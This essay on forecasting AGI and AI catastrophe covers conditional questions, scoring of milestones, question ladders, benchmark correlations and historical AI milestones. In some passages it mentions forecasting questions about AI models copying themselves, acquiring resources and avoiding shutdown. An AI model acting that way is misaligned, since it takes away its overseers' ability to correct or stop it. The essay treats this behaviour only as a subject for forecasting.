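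One question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (a famous puzzle about whole numbers), one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium problem. The median worried participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. The question scored 0.29% of the maximum for the worried camp and zero for the sceptics. If AI solved one of these problems by then, the worried camp's median forecast of catastrophe would be 20%, compared with about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' median forecast would be 0.12%, compared with 0.10%.

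So in 2023, neither camp expected to be alarmed by the kind of result that Yudkowsky and Aaronson treated as an alarm in 2026. This is only weak evidence that the Riemann proof should change forecasts little, because participants spent at most ten minutes on the question and wrote little about their reasons. They were also forecasting catastrophe, and someone could conclude from the proof that AGI will come sooner without thinking catastrophe by 2100 more likely. Both camps already gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by then.

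In each camp, the top-scoring question before 2030 was whether people that camp trusted would change their minds. The worried camp's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk (2.43% of the maximum score). The sceptics' was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more (1.15%). These questions may be informative, but they don't help much in choosing milestones, because the trusted people would need a reason to change their minds.

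### Why one question rarely closes a gap

Rosenberg and colleagues also scored each question by its value of discrimination, which is two people's current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect, on average, after learning the answer. The researchers measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, based on how much accuracy each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. If the two people assign different probabilities to the answer, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. A negative score means that they can expect to disagree more after learning the answer.

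The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should reduce the disagreement by only about 5%.

The forecasts of that pair, who go by the aliases Blake and Yael, show why the figure is so low. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer was yes, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it was no, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Using a compromise of about 22%, the expected gap afterwards would be 21.7 points, one point less than before. Most of the expected narrowing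 comes from the case where METR finds nothing and Yael becomes a little less worried.

The balancing rule from the previous section explains why the gap shrinks so little. Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9% and Blake's average 0.2%, when each person's forecasts are weighted by their own probabilities of a yes and a no. If they had agreed on the chance of a yes, the average gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. A question can reduce the average gap in percentage points only if the two people disagree about how likely each answer is.

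A question could settle a large disagreement only if two people expected opposite answers but agreed on what each answer would mean. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused an economic transformation by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove 99% of their disagreement.

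Real disputes rarely rest on a single question like this. The Forecasting Research Institute, in its summary of the study, argues that if such a question existed, the two sides would already disagree less. That isn't strictly true, since Alice and Bob could go on disagreeing until 2030. But once people know that their whole dispute rests on one event, they can start gathering evidence about it, so a disagreement that has lasted through years of argument probably has several causes. The camps may also expect different things to happen between 2030 and 2100. And the sceptics started with such low probabilities that they had little room to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

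The pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute seemed to include a much better question. When the two groups imagined AI that beats human researchers at month-long projects, their forecasts of faster AI progress came close together. However, the event they were forecasting was much nearer in time, and the groups were closer to begin with. That result also covers only the case in which AI reaches the milestone. The value of discrimination also depends on what happens if AI misses it, which would probably push the groups further apart because the superforecasters' forecast would have to fall.

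### How to draw up a list

The forecaster should first write down a definition and date for the distant event, then ask people with different expectations what would change their minds. For AGI by 2035, a good question is "What could happen by the end of 2028, with at least a 10% chance, that would change your forecast a lot?" McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees tended to suggest dramatic but unlikely events, so it helps to press for likelier ones. Language models can also suggest questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a small contest in 2023 in which raters who didn't know who had written each question found those from a specially trained GPT-3.5 more informative, on average, than those written by people in the room. Dai and colleagues' results are a reason to score such questions before trusting them. The forecaster should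 also remove any candidate that overlaps with the definition of the distant event, because it will score well but give almost no warning.

For each candidate, the forecaster needs three probabilities: that AI will reach the milestone, that the distant event will happen if it does, and that the distant event will happen if it doesn't. If these don't average out to the present forecast, as the balancing rule requires, at least one of the numbers is wrong, possibly the present forecast. *The promise of conditional forecasting* gives the example of an expert who starts at 10%, works through a related question and gets answers that imply 13%.

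The same essay allows such mismatches to raise a question's score, because a question must be informative if thinking about it changed your mind. That confuses what the forecaster learned by thinking with what they will learn from the result, so it is better to correct inconsistent forecasts before scoring a question. The forecaster in the previous section planned to move from 30% to 45% after a success but to stay at 30% after a miss. The milestone seems to be worth 5% of the maximum score when measured against the 30% forecast, but it is worth 1.7% once the forecaster corrects the present forecast to 39%.

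Forecasters can then drop near-certain milestones. An answer can't remove more uncertainty about AGI than there is about the answer itself, so for someone who gives AGI a 30% chance, a milestone with a 99% chance can remove at most 9% of the uncertainty about AGI, and usually far less. Sometimes a higher threshold or an earlier deadline can make such a milestone useful, as with the RE-Bench question in the previous section. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends avoiding near-certain answers and variations on a single question when writing smaller questions. Two milestones that AI will almost certainly reach or miss together are worth little more than one.

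The score should not be the only test. Later milestones tend to score higher, so it is fairer to compare candidates with similar deadlines. A separate list of unlikely events that would call for a large update is also useful. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave about a 0.2% chance that AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The question therefore scored very low, but if the disasters had happened, the sceptics would have raised their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. Deciding on such an update in advance makes it harder to explain the event away later.

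Finally, each milestone needs rules for deciding whether AI has reached it, and these rules can easily fail to capture the original idea. Both camps in the 2023 study thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down. The question written to test this asked for four peer-reviewed demonstrations by 2030, and it scored zero in both camps. One participant thought such a demonstration would not be very difficult to produce. To avoid this kind of mismatch, McCaslin and colleagues' question writers drafted several versions of each question and looked for ways the answer could be yes without the event the expert had in mind, or no even if that event happened.

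Precise rules also have to keep working as the industry changes. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* warns that a question about "leading labs" can go wrong if it lists today's leaders, since a newcomer may overtake them. Its author's forecasting group instead counted any lab that had trained a model in the last two years with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run to date. This works only if someone keeps good records of training runs, and the essay expresses doubt that such data will always be available. If a rule proves impractical and has to be reworded, a yes may no longer mean the same thing, so the forecaster should estimate the three probabilities again.

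## Linking several milestones in a ladder of questions

A forecaster who has chosen a handful of milestones will see the results one at a time and must decide how much each adds to the earlier ones. The milestones usually form a question ladder, a set of forecasting questions about achievements of rising difficulty whose answers are correlated. They are correlated because a few companies train the same models for mathematics, programming and office work, with the same chips, similar methods and the same investors' money. A shortage of chips or money would delay nearly every milestone, and a better training method would bring many of them forward.

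Forecasting errors fit this picture. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Those who were too optimistic were mostly heads of AI companies, and only by a little. If errors about different milestones were unrelated, we would expect some milestones to arrive early and others late. A run of misses in one direction looks more like a single mistake about the pace of progress that affected every forecast.

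Forecasters who ignore the correlation can go wrong in either direction. Milestone A in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which raised a 30% forecast of AGI to 44%. If AI reaches four milestones like it, multiplying the odds by 1.8 for each one raises the forecast to 82%. But if the four are so closely linked that AI was bound to reach all or none, the last three successes add no evidence, and the forecast should stay at 44%.

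The opposite mistake is to multiply the probabilities of steps that must all happen as if the steps were independent. Suppose AGI needs five advances, each with a 40% chance of arriving in time. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 1%. Now suppose AI progress has a 40% chance of being fast, which would give each advance a 90% chance, and a 60% chance of being slow, which would give each about a 7% chance. Each advance still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now 24%.

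### Ten steps and a probability of 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten steps of this kind. They wrote the paper for a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, quickly and at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already at work on a large scale, which they called transformative AGI. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in several forecasting competitions, so unfamiliarity with AI or probability doesn't explain their low estimate.

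| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
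| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The five technical steps alone come to about 1%, and the chance of then avoiding all five kinds of derailment is about 38%.

Multiplying is valid even when the steps are correlated, because the probability that A and B both happen is always the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The method fails when people don't fully imagine the world in which the earlier steps have succeeded, or when a step on the list isn't really necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver's six-stage estimate of Donald Trump's chances, which proved far too low. Defenders of the method reply that businesses use it successfully to estimate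 how many visitors will become customers, but businesses can measure each stage on thousands of people, and nobody can do that for AGI.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the objection and admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". If all ten steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of 58% to give their answer and 79% to reach 10%. They defend the list as generic enough to cover many routes to AGI. They also say that their figures are properly conditional. For example, they expect a world on track for transformative AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster, but also to have more regulation and a higher risk of war.

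One critic objected that progress on one step can make up for a lack of progress on another, since better algorithms need less hardware. The critic compared the method to calculating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. That gives 1 in 32, when the right answer is 1 in 2. The authors replied that they had avoided this mistake because their probabilities were conditional. This only partly answers the objection, because conditioning doesn't help if a step is unnecessary. But the paper does allow for some trade-offs, as its 16% for running costs combines a range of software needs with a range of hardware improvements.

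Another critic said the 30% chance that war derails AGI didn't seem to be fully conditional on the earlier steps in the list. That estimate comes largely from the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. But the earlier steps already assume a massive expansion of chip production, which would presumably make the world less dependent on Taiwan. The authors called this a great criticism and said they might have relied too much on today's distribution of factories.

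The same critic pointed out that the list includes events that could push AGI off course but none that could push it back on. Adding three such events at 5% each would raise the total from 0.4% to about 14%. The authors agreed that including them was reasonable and would give much higher numbers. But 5% may be too high. If the five technical steps together have only a 1% chance, most futures miss the date by a long way, and one lucky event would not be enough to meet it. At 1% for each event, the total is about 3%.

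The paper also shows why milestones can matter more than they seem to. It acknowledges that its second step depends on the timing of the first, since algorithms invented in 2038 would leave only a few years for training. Evidence that the algorithms will arrive sooner should therefore raise the probabilities of both steps. If a year of fast progress persuades someone to raise only the first step, from 60% to 80%, the total rises from 0.4% to 0.5%. If the same progress persuades them to raise all five technical steps to, say, 80%, 70%, 40%, 75% and 65%, the total rises to 4%, about ten times the original estimate.

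### Clusters of small questions

The idea of linking many small questions to a large one comes from geopolitics. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, described a trade-off between rigour and relevance (Tetlock, 2015). Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable, but a forecasting tournament can only score forecasts of specific outcomes such as Spanish bond yields, which by themselves reveal little about the eurozone. Tetlock's solution was the question cluster, a group of small questions with clear answers that together bear on the large one. A cluster on whether China was becoming more aggressive might cover clashes with Japan around disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, drone sales and defence spending.

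Forecasters make the cluster Bayesian by giving each possible answer a likelihood ratio between two rival views of the large question. Tetlock also hoped that opposing camps of commentators would each nominate ten or twenty questions. A camp would win by forecasting both sets of questions better than its opponents.

Margaret Levi, a political scientist in the audience, objected that each event might have its own local cause, so even several of them wouldn't show that a country had become more aggressive. Tetlock agreed that this was possible, but said that a cluster covers several somewhat distinct things and can change which side of a debate looks stronger. The distinctness matters because six incidents that all follow from one dispute over fishing are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

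Muehlhauser's *Tetlock wants suggestions for strong AI signposts* applied the idea to AI, with small yes-or-no questions that together bear on the arrival of strong AI. Tetlock later worked on the study by McCaslin and colleagues, which used conditional trees. These are simplified Bayesian networks, or diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on the others.

### A model with a shared speed

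A ladder of AI questions should link dates, because when AI reaches a milestone often matters more than whether it ever does. Suppose a forecaster's median is 24 months for a milestone and 96 months for the distant event, and AI reaches the milestone after 18 months.

Suppose a forecaster expected a milestone after 24 months and a more distant event after 96, but the milestone arrived after 18. If AI had a one-time push that saved six months, the forecaster should keep the 72-month gap between the two and expect the distant event after 90 months. If everything is moving proportionally faster, each wait shrinks to 18/24, or 75%, of what the forecaster expected, and the distant event comes after 72 months. If the milestone was just easier than it looked, the forecast should stay at 96 months.

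The forecaster usually can't tell which of these happened, but can divide the surprise between the general pace of AI and the particular task:

arrival time = expected time × pace factor × task factor

The pace factor is the same for every milestone and for the distant event, while each has its own task factor. A pace factor of 0.8 means that everything takes 80% as long as expected. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

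log(arrival time / expected time) = log(pace factor) + log(task factor)

Suppose both logs have a standard deviation of 0.4 around zero. This means that the forecaster sees about a two-thirds chance that each factor will be between 0.67 and 1.5. The update then takes four steps:

1. The surprise is log(18/24) = −0.288.
2. The share of it to put down to pace is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
3. The new estimate of the log pace factor is 0.5 × −0.288 = −0.144, which makes the pace factor 0.866.
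4. The new median for the distant event is 96 × 0.866 = 83 months.

These 83 months are counted from the original forecast. When the milestone arrives, 65 months remain, while the forecaster had expected 78 to remain at that point. An early milestone mostly makes very slow progress less likely, so the late end of the forecast moves much more than the early end. Before the milestone, the model gives the distant event an 80% chance of arriving between 46 and 198 months, and afterwards between 44 and 156.

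In this model, keeping the gap fixed implies strong views, though it may look like the neutral choice. A forecaster would reach 90 months only by attributing 22% of the surprise to pace, which makes sense if they are nearly twice as unsure about the task as about the pace.

Now suppose four milestones, each with a median forecast of 24 months, all arrive after 18 months. If their task factors are independent, easy and hard tasks tend to cancel out, and the variance of the average task error falls from 0.16 to 0.16/4 = 0.04. The share of the early arrival due to pace rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, and the forecast for the distant event moves from 96 months to 96 × 0.75^0.8 = 76 months.

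If the task errors have a correlation of 0.5, they cancel less. The variance of their average is 0.16 × (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.10, so the share due to pace is 0.16 / 0.26 = 0.62 and the forecast moves to 80 months. In general, n milestones whose task errors have a correlation of r carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so the four here are equivalent to 1.6. Even an unlimited number of such milestones would lower the forecast only to 79 months.

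| Assumption | Median for the distant event |
|---|---|
| The milestone was just easier than it looked | 96 months |
| The gap stays fixed | 90 months |
| One early milestone, equal uncertainty about pace and task | 83 months |
| Four early milestones, task errors correlated at 0.5 | 80 months |
| Four early milestones, independent task errors | 76 months |
| Everything speeds up in proportion | 72 months |

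Before discounting correlated milestones, a forecaster should ask why they are correlated, because the correlation can justify either a smaller update or a larger one. Suppose all four milestones are in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If automatic checking doesn't help with the distant event, its median should stay at 80 months, which roughly puts Gary Marcus's view of the Riemann proof into numbers. But if the distant event is the automation of AI research, and automatic scoring helps there just as much, the part of the error that the four milestones share also applies to the distant event, and its median falls to about 74 months.

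Forecasters have to count late milestones as well as early ones. If two of the four milestones take 18 months and the other two take 32, the surprises cancel exactly and the forecast stays at 96 months. Someone who counts only the early ones will keep shortening the forecast without good reason.

The forecast's starting date also affects the answer. If the forecaster had settled on the same calendar dates a year earlier, the milestone would have taken 30 months instead of the expected 36, which is a proportionally smaller surprise. With the same uncertainties, the distant event would then move only to 87 months, counting from the later start. The model also assumes that the pace is steady, though unknown. If AI increasingly speeds up AI research, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, the later stages could shrink by more than the earlier ones.

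### How closely AI abilities move together

To choose the numbers well, a forecaster would want a long record of milestones and how early or late each came. The nearest substitute is a large body of benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* measures how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models, with 1 meaning an identical order and 0 no relation. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

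This agreement is why the Epoch Capabilities Index uses a single scale. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each of the index's 41 benchmarks using models tested on several of them, and gives models more credit for doing well on the harder ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that a single number predicts benchmark scores well. They don't think it fully describes a model's abilities, since one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images.

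Other researchers have used factor analysis and related methods, which look for a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlated scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) on twelve benchmarks and found that one component accounts for 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. But both studies took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a figure of only about half, using Epoch's own data.

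Smaller samples give less stable results. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, yet scores on a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge have a correlation of just 0.04. Some of the correlations between pairs of tests may be based on as few as five models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning.

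Zhu's study is the most useful for forecasting transformative AI because four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. When Zhu held out each of these four in turn, the average score on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the differences between models, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. Tests that resemble jobs therefore mostly follow the same general score as academic tests. However, the other eleven still included three of the work-like benchmarks, which made the prediction easier.

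All these figures are probably higher than the correlation that a question ladder needs. Children's heights and vocabularies are strongly correlated, but only because both grow with age, and a child who is tall for their age doesn't necessarily know more words. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so two benchmarks will rank such models in the same order even if early success on one gives no reason to expect early success on the other. Epoch AI warns about this, citing METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

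Zhu tried to remove the effect by adjusting every score for the model's release date. After the adjustment, the main factor accounted for 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%. Because the sample was small, the true fall could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 percentage points. Zhu also reports that when Kearns adjusted another leaderboard for model size, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

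In the shared-speed model, equal uncertainty about pace and task means a correlation of 0.5 between the surprises on the milestone and the distant event. Kearns' 0.48 would give 84 months instead of 83, and Epoch's 0.73 would give 78. So for a single milestone, the choice between these figures changes the answer by about half a year. The closeness of 0.48 to 0.5 is little evidence that 0.5 is right, because Kearns' figure describes differences between models rather than between forecasts and arrival dates.

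Correlations can also come from what companies choose to work on. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want many abilities and developers pay for all of them.

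Epoch finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern in its data. Some models were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the most extreme examples were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the improvement hadn't fully spread to mathematics. About a year later, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, so the weakness in mathematics didn't last. That fits the deep world, but it also fits a contingent world in which Anthropic decided to work on mathematics.

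The difference matters most for a distant event that includes tasks nobody is yet training AI to do. Early milestones in mathematics and coding are evidence about those tasks too in a deep world, but in a contingent world they are evidence only as long as funding continues and developers spend it on the missing abilities.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what transformative AI would need. They consist of tasks that people can score at reasonable cost. Zhu cautions that agreement within a leaderboard doesn't show whether the scores predict real professional work. No benchmark covers building power plants or the risk of war, which are among Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten steps. Benchmarks are probably linked more weakly to the transformation of society than to each other.

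### The ladder on Metaculus

Metaculus has had a simple question ladder for years, with one question on when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system and another on the first general one. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* sets out the criteria. The table shows Metaculus's forecasts from mid-2026, before the mathematical results of the autumn.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
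|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | Scores 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense in reading | Scores at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large set of exam questions |
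| Mathematics or programming | Matches a 75th-percentile student on SAT mathematics, from images, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark with its first answer |
| Play or physical skill | Explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |
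| Median date | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Neither set of criteria closely matches the usual idea of AGI. The tasks are all short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to do an office job. But a very capable chatbot might fail a Turing test because it refuses requests that a person would handle differently, such as for help with chemical weapons. Developers also rarely disclose how many SAT exams were in their training data. In the summer that AI got full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad, forecasters still expected weakly general AI to be another year away, so school mathematics was very unlikely to be the obstacle.

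The weak question therefore depends partly on whether anyone trains and tests a system in the required way. This may explain why its median is about 17 months later than in the older forecasts recorded in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, while the median for general AI is slightly earlier. If a single speed of AI progress drove both forecasts, they would have moved in the same direction.

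Subtracting one median from the other gives a gap of 38 months between weakly general and general AI. But a separate Metaculus question on the gap, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), had a median of only 28.1 months in mid-2026. That median should be the longer of the two, because the question runs until the first superintelligent AI, which should if anything arrive later than general AI. The older forecasts had a similar discrepancy, with 57 months by subtraction and about 26 on the gap question.

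Some of it probably comes from who answers. Only 357 people had forecast the gap, compared with 1,800 or more for each of the dates, and people forget to update old forecasts. But a single, perfectly consistent forecaster could also give medians that don't subtract. Suppose someone thinks that three futures are equally likely:

| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick throughout | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
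| A long stall after weak AI | 2028 | 2033 | 5 years |
| A slow start, then quick | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| **Median** | **2028** | **2031** | **1 year** |

The median dates are three years apart, but the median gap is one year. The median date for weakly general AI comes from the future with the long stall, and the median date for general AI comes from the one with the slow start, so subtracting them compares different futures. With averages, the difference between the dates does equal the average gap, which here is two years and four months. But averages are awkward for general AI because a small chance that it takes a century can dominate them. It is better to ask for the gap directly, or to ask when general AI will arrive given a particular date for weakly general AI.

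The shared-speed model can give a rough answer to that conditional question. Counting from the start of July 2026, the medians were 14 months for weakly general AI and 52 for general AI. Suppose the weak system arrives in half the expected time, in February 2027. When the two forecasts are not equally uncertain, the share of the surprise to pass on is:

share = correlation × spread of the distant event / spread of the milestone

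The middle half of the Metaculus forecast runs from about 3 to 40 months for weakly general AI and from about 21 to 123 months for general AI, so on a log scale the second spread is about two-thirds of the first. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is about a third, and the median for general AI moves to 52 × 0.5^(1/3) = 41 months, or December 2029. A fixed gap would have given April 2030, and full proportional scaling would have given September 2028. The estimate is approximate because the spreads partly reflect disagreement between forecasters. If the weak system arrived early only because someone ran the right Turing test, even an 11-month change would be too large.

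## What followed when earlier milestones were reached

AI has now reached many of the achievements that people once treated as signs of general intelligence, so forecasters can estimate how often AI reaches a milestone without transformative AI following soon after. The table covers seven of these achievements.

| Milestone | What some people expected it to show | Reached | Kind of system | What followed within five years |
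|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | General intelligence | 1997 | Special-purpose chess computer | Equally strong chess programs on ordinary computers |
| Beating a top Go player | AI nearly as good as human intelligence | 2016 | Special-purpose program built with general learning methods | One program for Go, chess and shogi; AI that predicts protein shapes |
| Scoring 90% on Winograd schemas | Common sense | 2019 | General language model with extra training | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
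| Driverless taxis open to the public | A solution to much of real-world AI | 2020, near Phoenix | Special-purpose system with detailed maps and remote helpers | About 2,000 taxis in the United States |
| Passing a five-minute Turing test | Machines that think | 2025 | General language model playing a character | Five years not yet over |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Anything from a narrow skill to the last step before superhuman AI | 2025 | General reasoning models | Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, within 16 months |
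| Proving an open research-level theorem | Inventiveness | 1996, and on a large scale in 2026 | A special-purpose theorem prover, then general models | After 1996, more results in similar kinds of algebra; after 2026, not yet known |

### Chess and Go

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A year later, with their colleague Cliff Shaw, they wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that a program able to do so would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry.

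IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It used chips designed for chess to examine about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. Five years later, the main difference was that top chess programs no longer needed special chips. In 2002 the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, could only draw a match against Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on a PC with eight processors.

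Some people had expected computers to win at chess in this way. In the early 1990s the linguist Noam Chomsky said that a program beating a grandmaster was about as interesting as a bulldozer lifting more than a weightlifter. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is usually among the optimists about AI, extrapolated the steady rise in chess programs' ratings and predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998. He added that people would then probably think less of chess, rather than more of computers. Anyone following the ratings would have expected the victory, which mostly reflected faster hardware.

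Attention then moved to Go, which has far more possible moves per turn than chess. Nobody knew how to write a formula for judging a Go position. In July 1997 George Johnson wrote in *The New York Times* that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played the game, told Johnson that this might take a hundred years or longer.

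It took 19 years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. It had learned to judge positions from records of human games and from playing against itself. AlphaGo could play only Go, but its methods worked elsewhere. By the end of 2017 its successor AlphaZero had learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone, and in 2020 DeepMind used deep learning again in AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins with an accuracy that biologists had sought for decades. AlphaGo's win was an early sign of how much machines could learn for themselves, and forecasters who had learned from chess to ignore board games would have missed it. Taking Johnson's sentence literally, though, would have led them to expect far too much.

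AI's win at Go doesn't seem to have led AI experts to expect human-level AI sooner. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, the median date was between 2040 and 2050. Walsh (2017), *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, found later medians, 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, though Walsh had thought recent advances might make the dates earlier. The comparison is rough, because 72 of the 170 people in the older survey came from a conference on AGI, and they tended to expect AGI early.

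### Conversation and common sense

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 asking whether a computer can pass for a person in a typed conversation, instead of whether it can think. He expected that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes. The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that a machine could in principle pass by looking up stored replies to every possible conversation, which would take no intelligence.

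In a Turing test published in 2025 by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time, then judged which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture, but only 36% of the time when it didn't. No machine in the experiment used the method Ned Block had imagined, which was to look up replies in a stored list of conversations. Still, the effect of the instructions suggests that the test partly measures acting. GPT-4.5 was also already answering questions, translating and writing code before it took the test, so its pass gave forecasters little new information about what it could do.

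Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed Winograd schemas in 2012 as a better test. Each schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", followed by a question about what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so a reader seems to need to know something about how objects fit into one another. The three researchers designed the test so that "having full access to a large corpus of English text might not help much".

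At a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the best program got 58% right. By 2019, language models trained on enormous amounts of English text, with some extra training on similar puzzles, scored over 90%. Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the test, later agreed in an article with Gary Marcus and others that AI had defeated it. But they didn't think the models had acquired common sense, which the designers had wrongly expected a machine to need.

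Yet this milestone preceded a larger broadening of AI's abilities than any other in the table that is more than five years old. The same kind of model, made larger and trained to follow instructions, became ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. A forecaster in 2019 could have reasoned that nobody had built these models to resolve pronouns, so whatever made them good at it might make them good at other things too. The forecaster could not have inferred this from the score alone, because a program written specially for Winograd schemas might have got the same score.

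### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are a milestone that arrived later than its promoters expected. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. By July 2021 Musk said that self-driving in general "requires solving a large part of real-world AI".

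Waymo had not solved a large part of real-world AI. Its cars drove only in areas the company had mapped in detail, and could request advice from remote staff when a situation was unclear. Nearly five years later, in August 2025, it had about 2,000 taxis in the United States, which has some 280 million registered vehicles.

Self-driving cars were clearly behind schedule in 2020 and 2021, but this turned out to be a poor reason to push back forecasts of AGI, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrived in the next two years. Driving was slow partly because it demands much more reliability than a chatbot, which is useful even if one answer in ten is bad. A car that mishandled one junction in ten would be lethal. In the terms of the previous section, most of the delay was due to the task and little to the pace. A delay in such a field is therefore weak evidence against progress in fields that tolerate mistakes,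 though it is better evidence about jobs in which one mistake can be fatal.

### From competition medals to open problems

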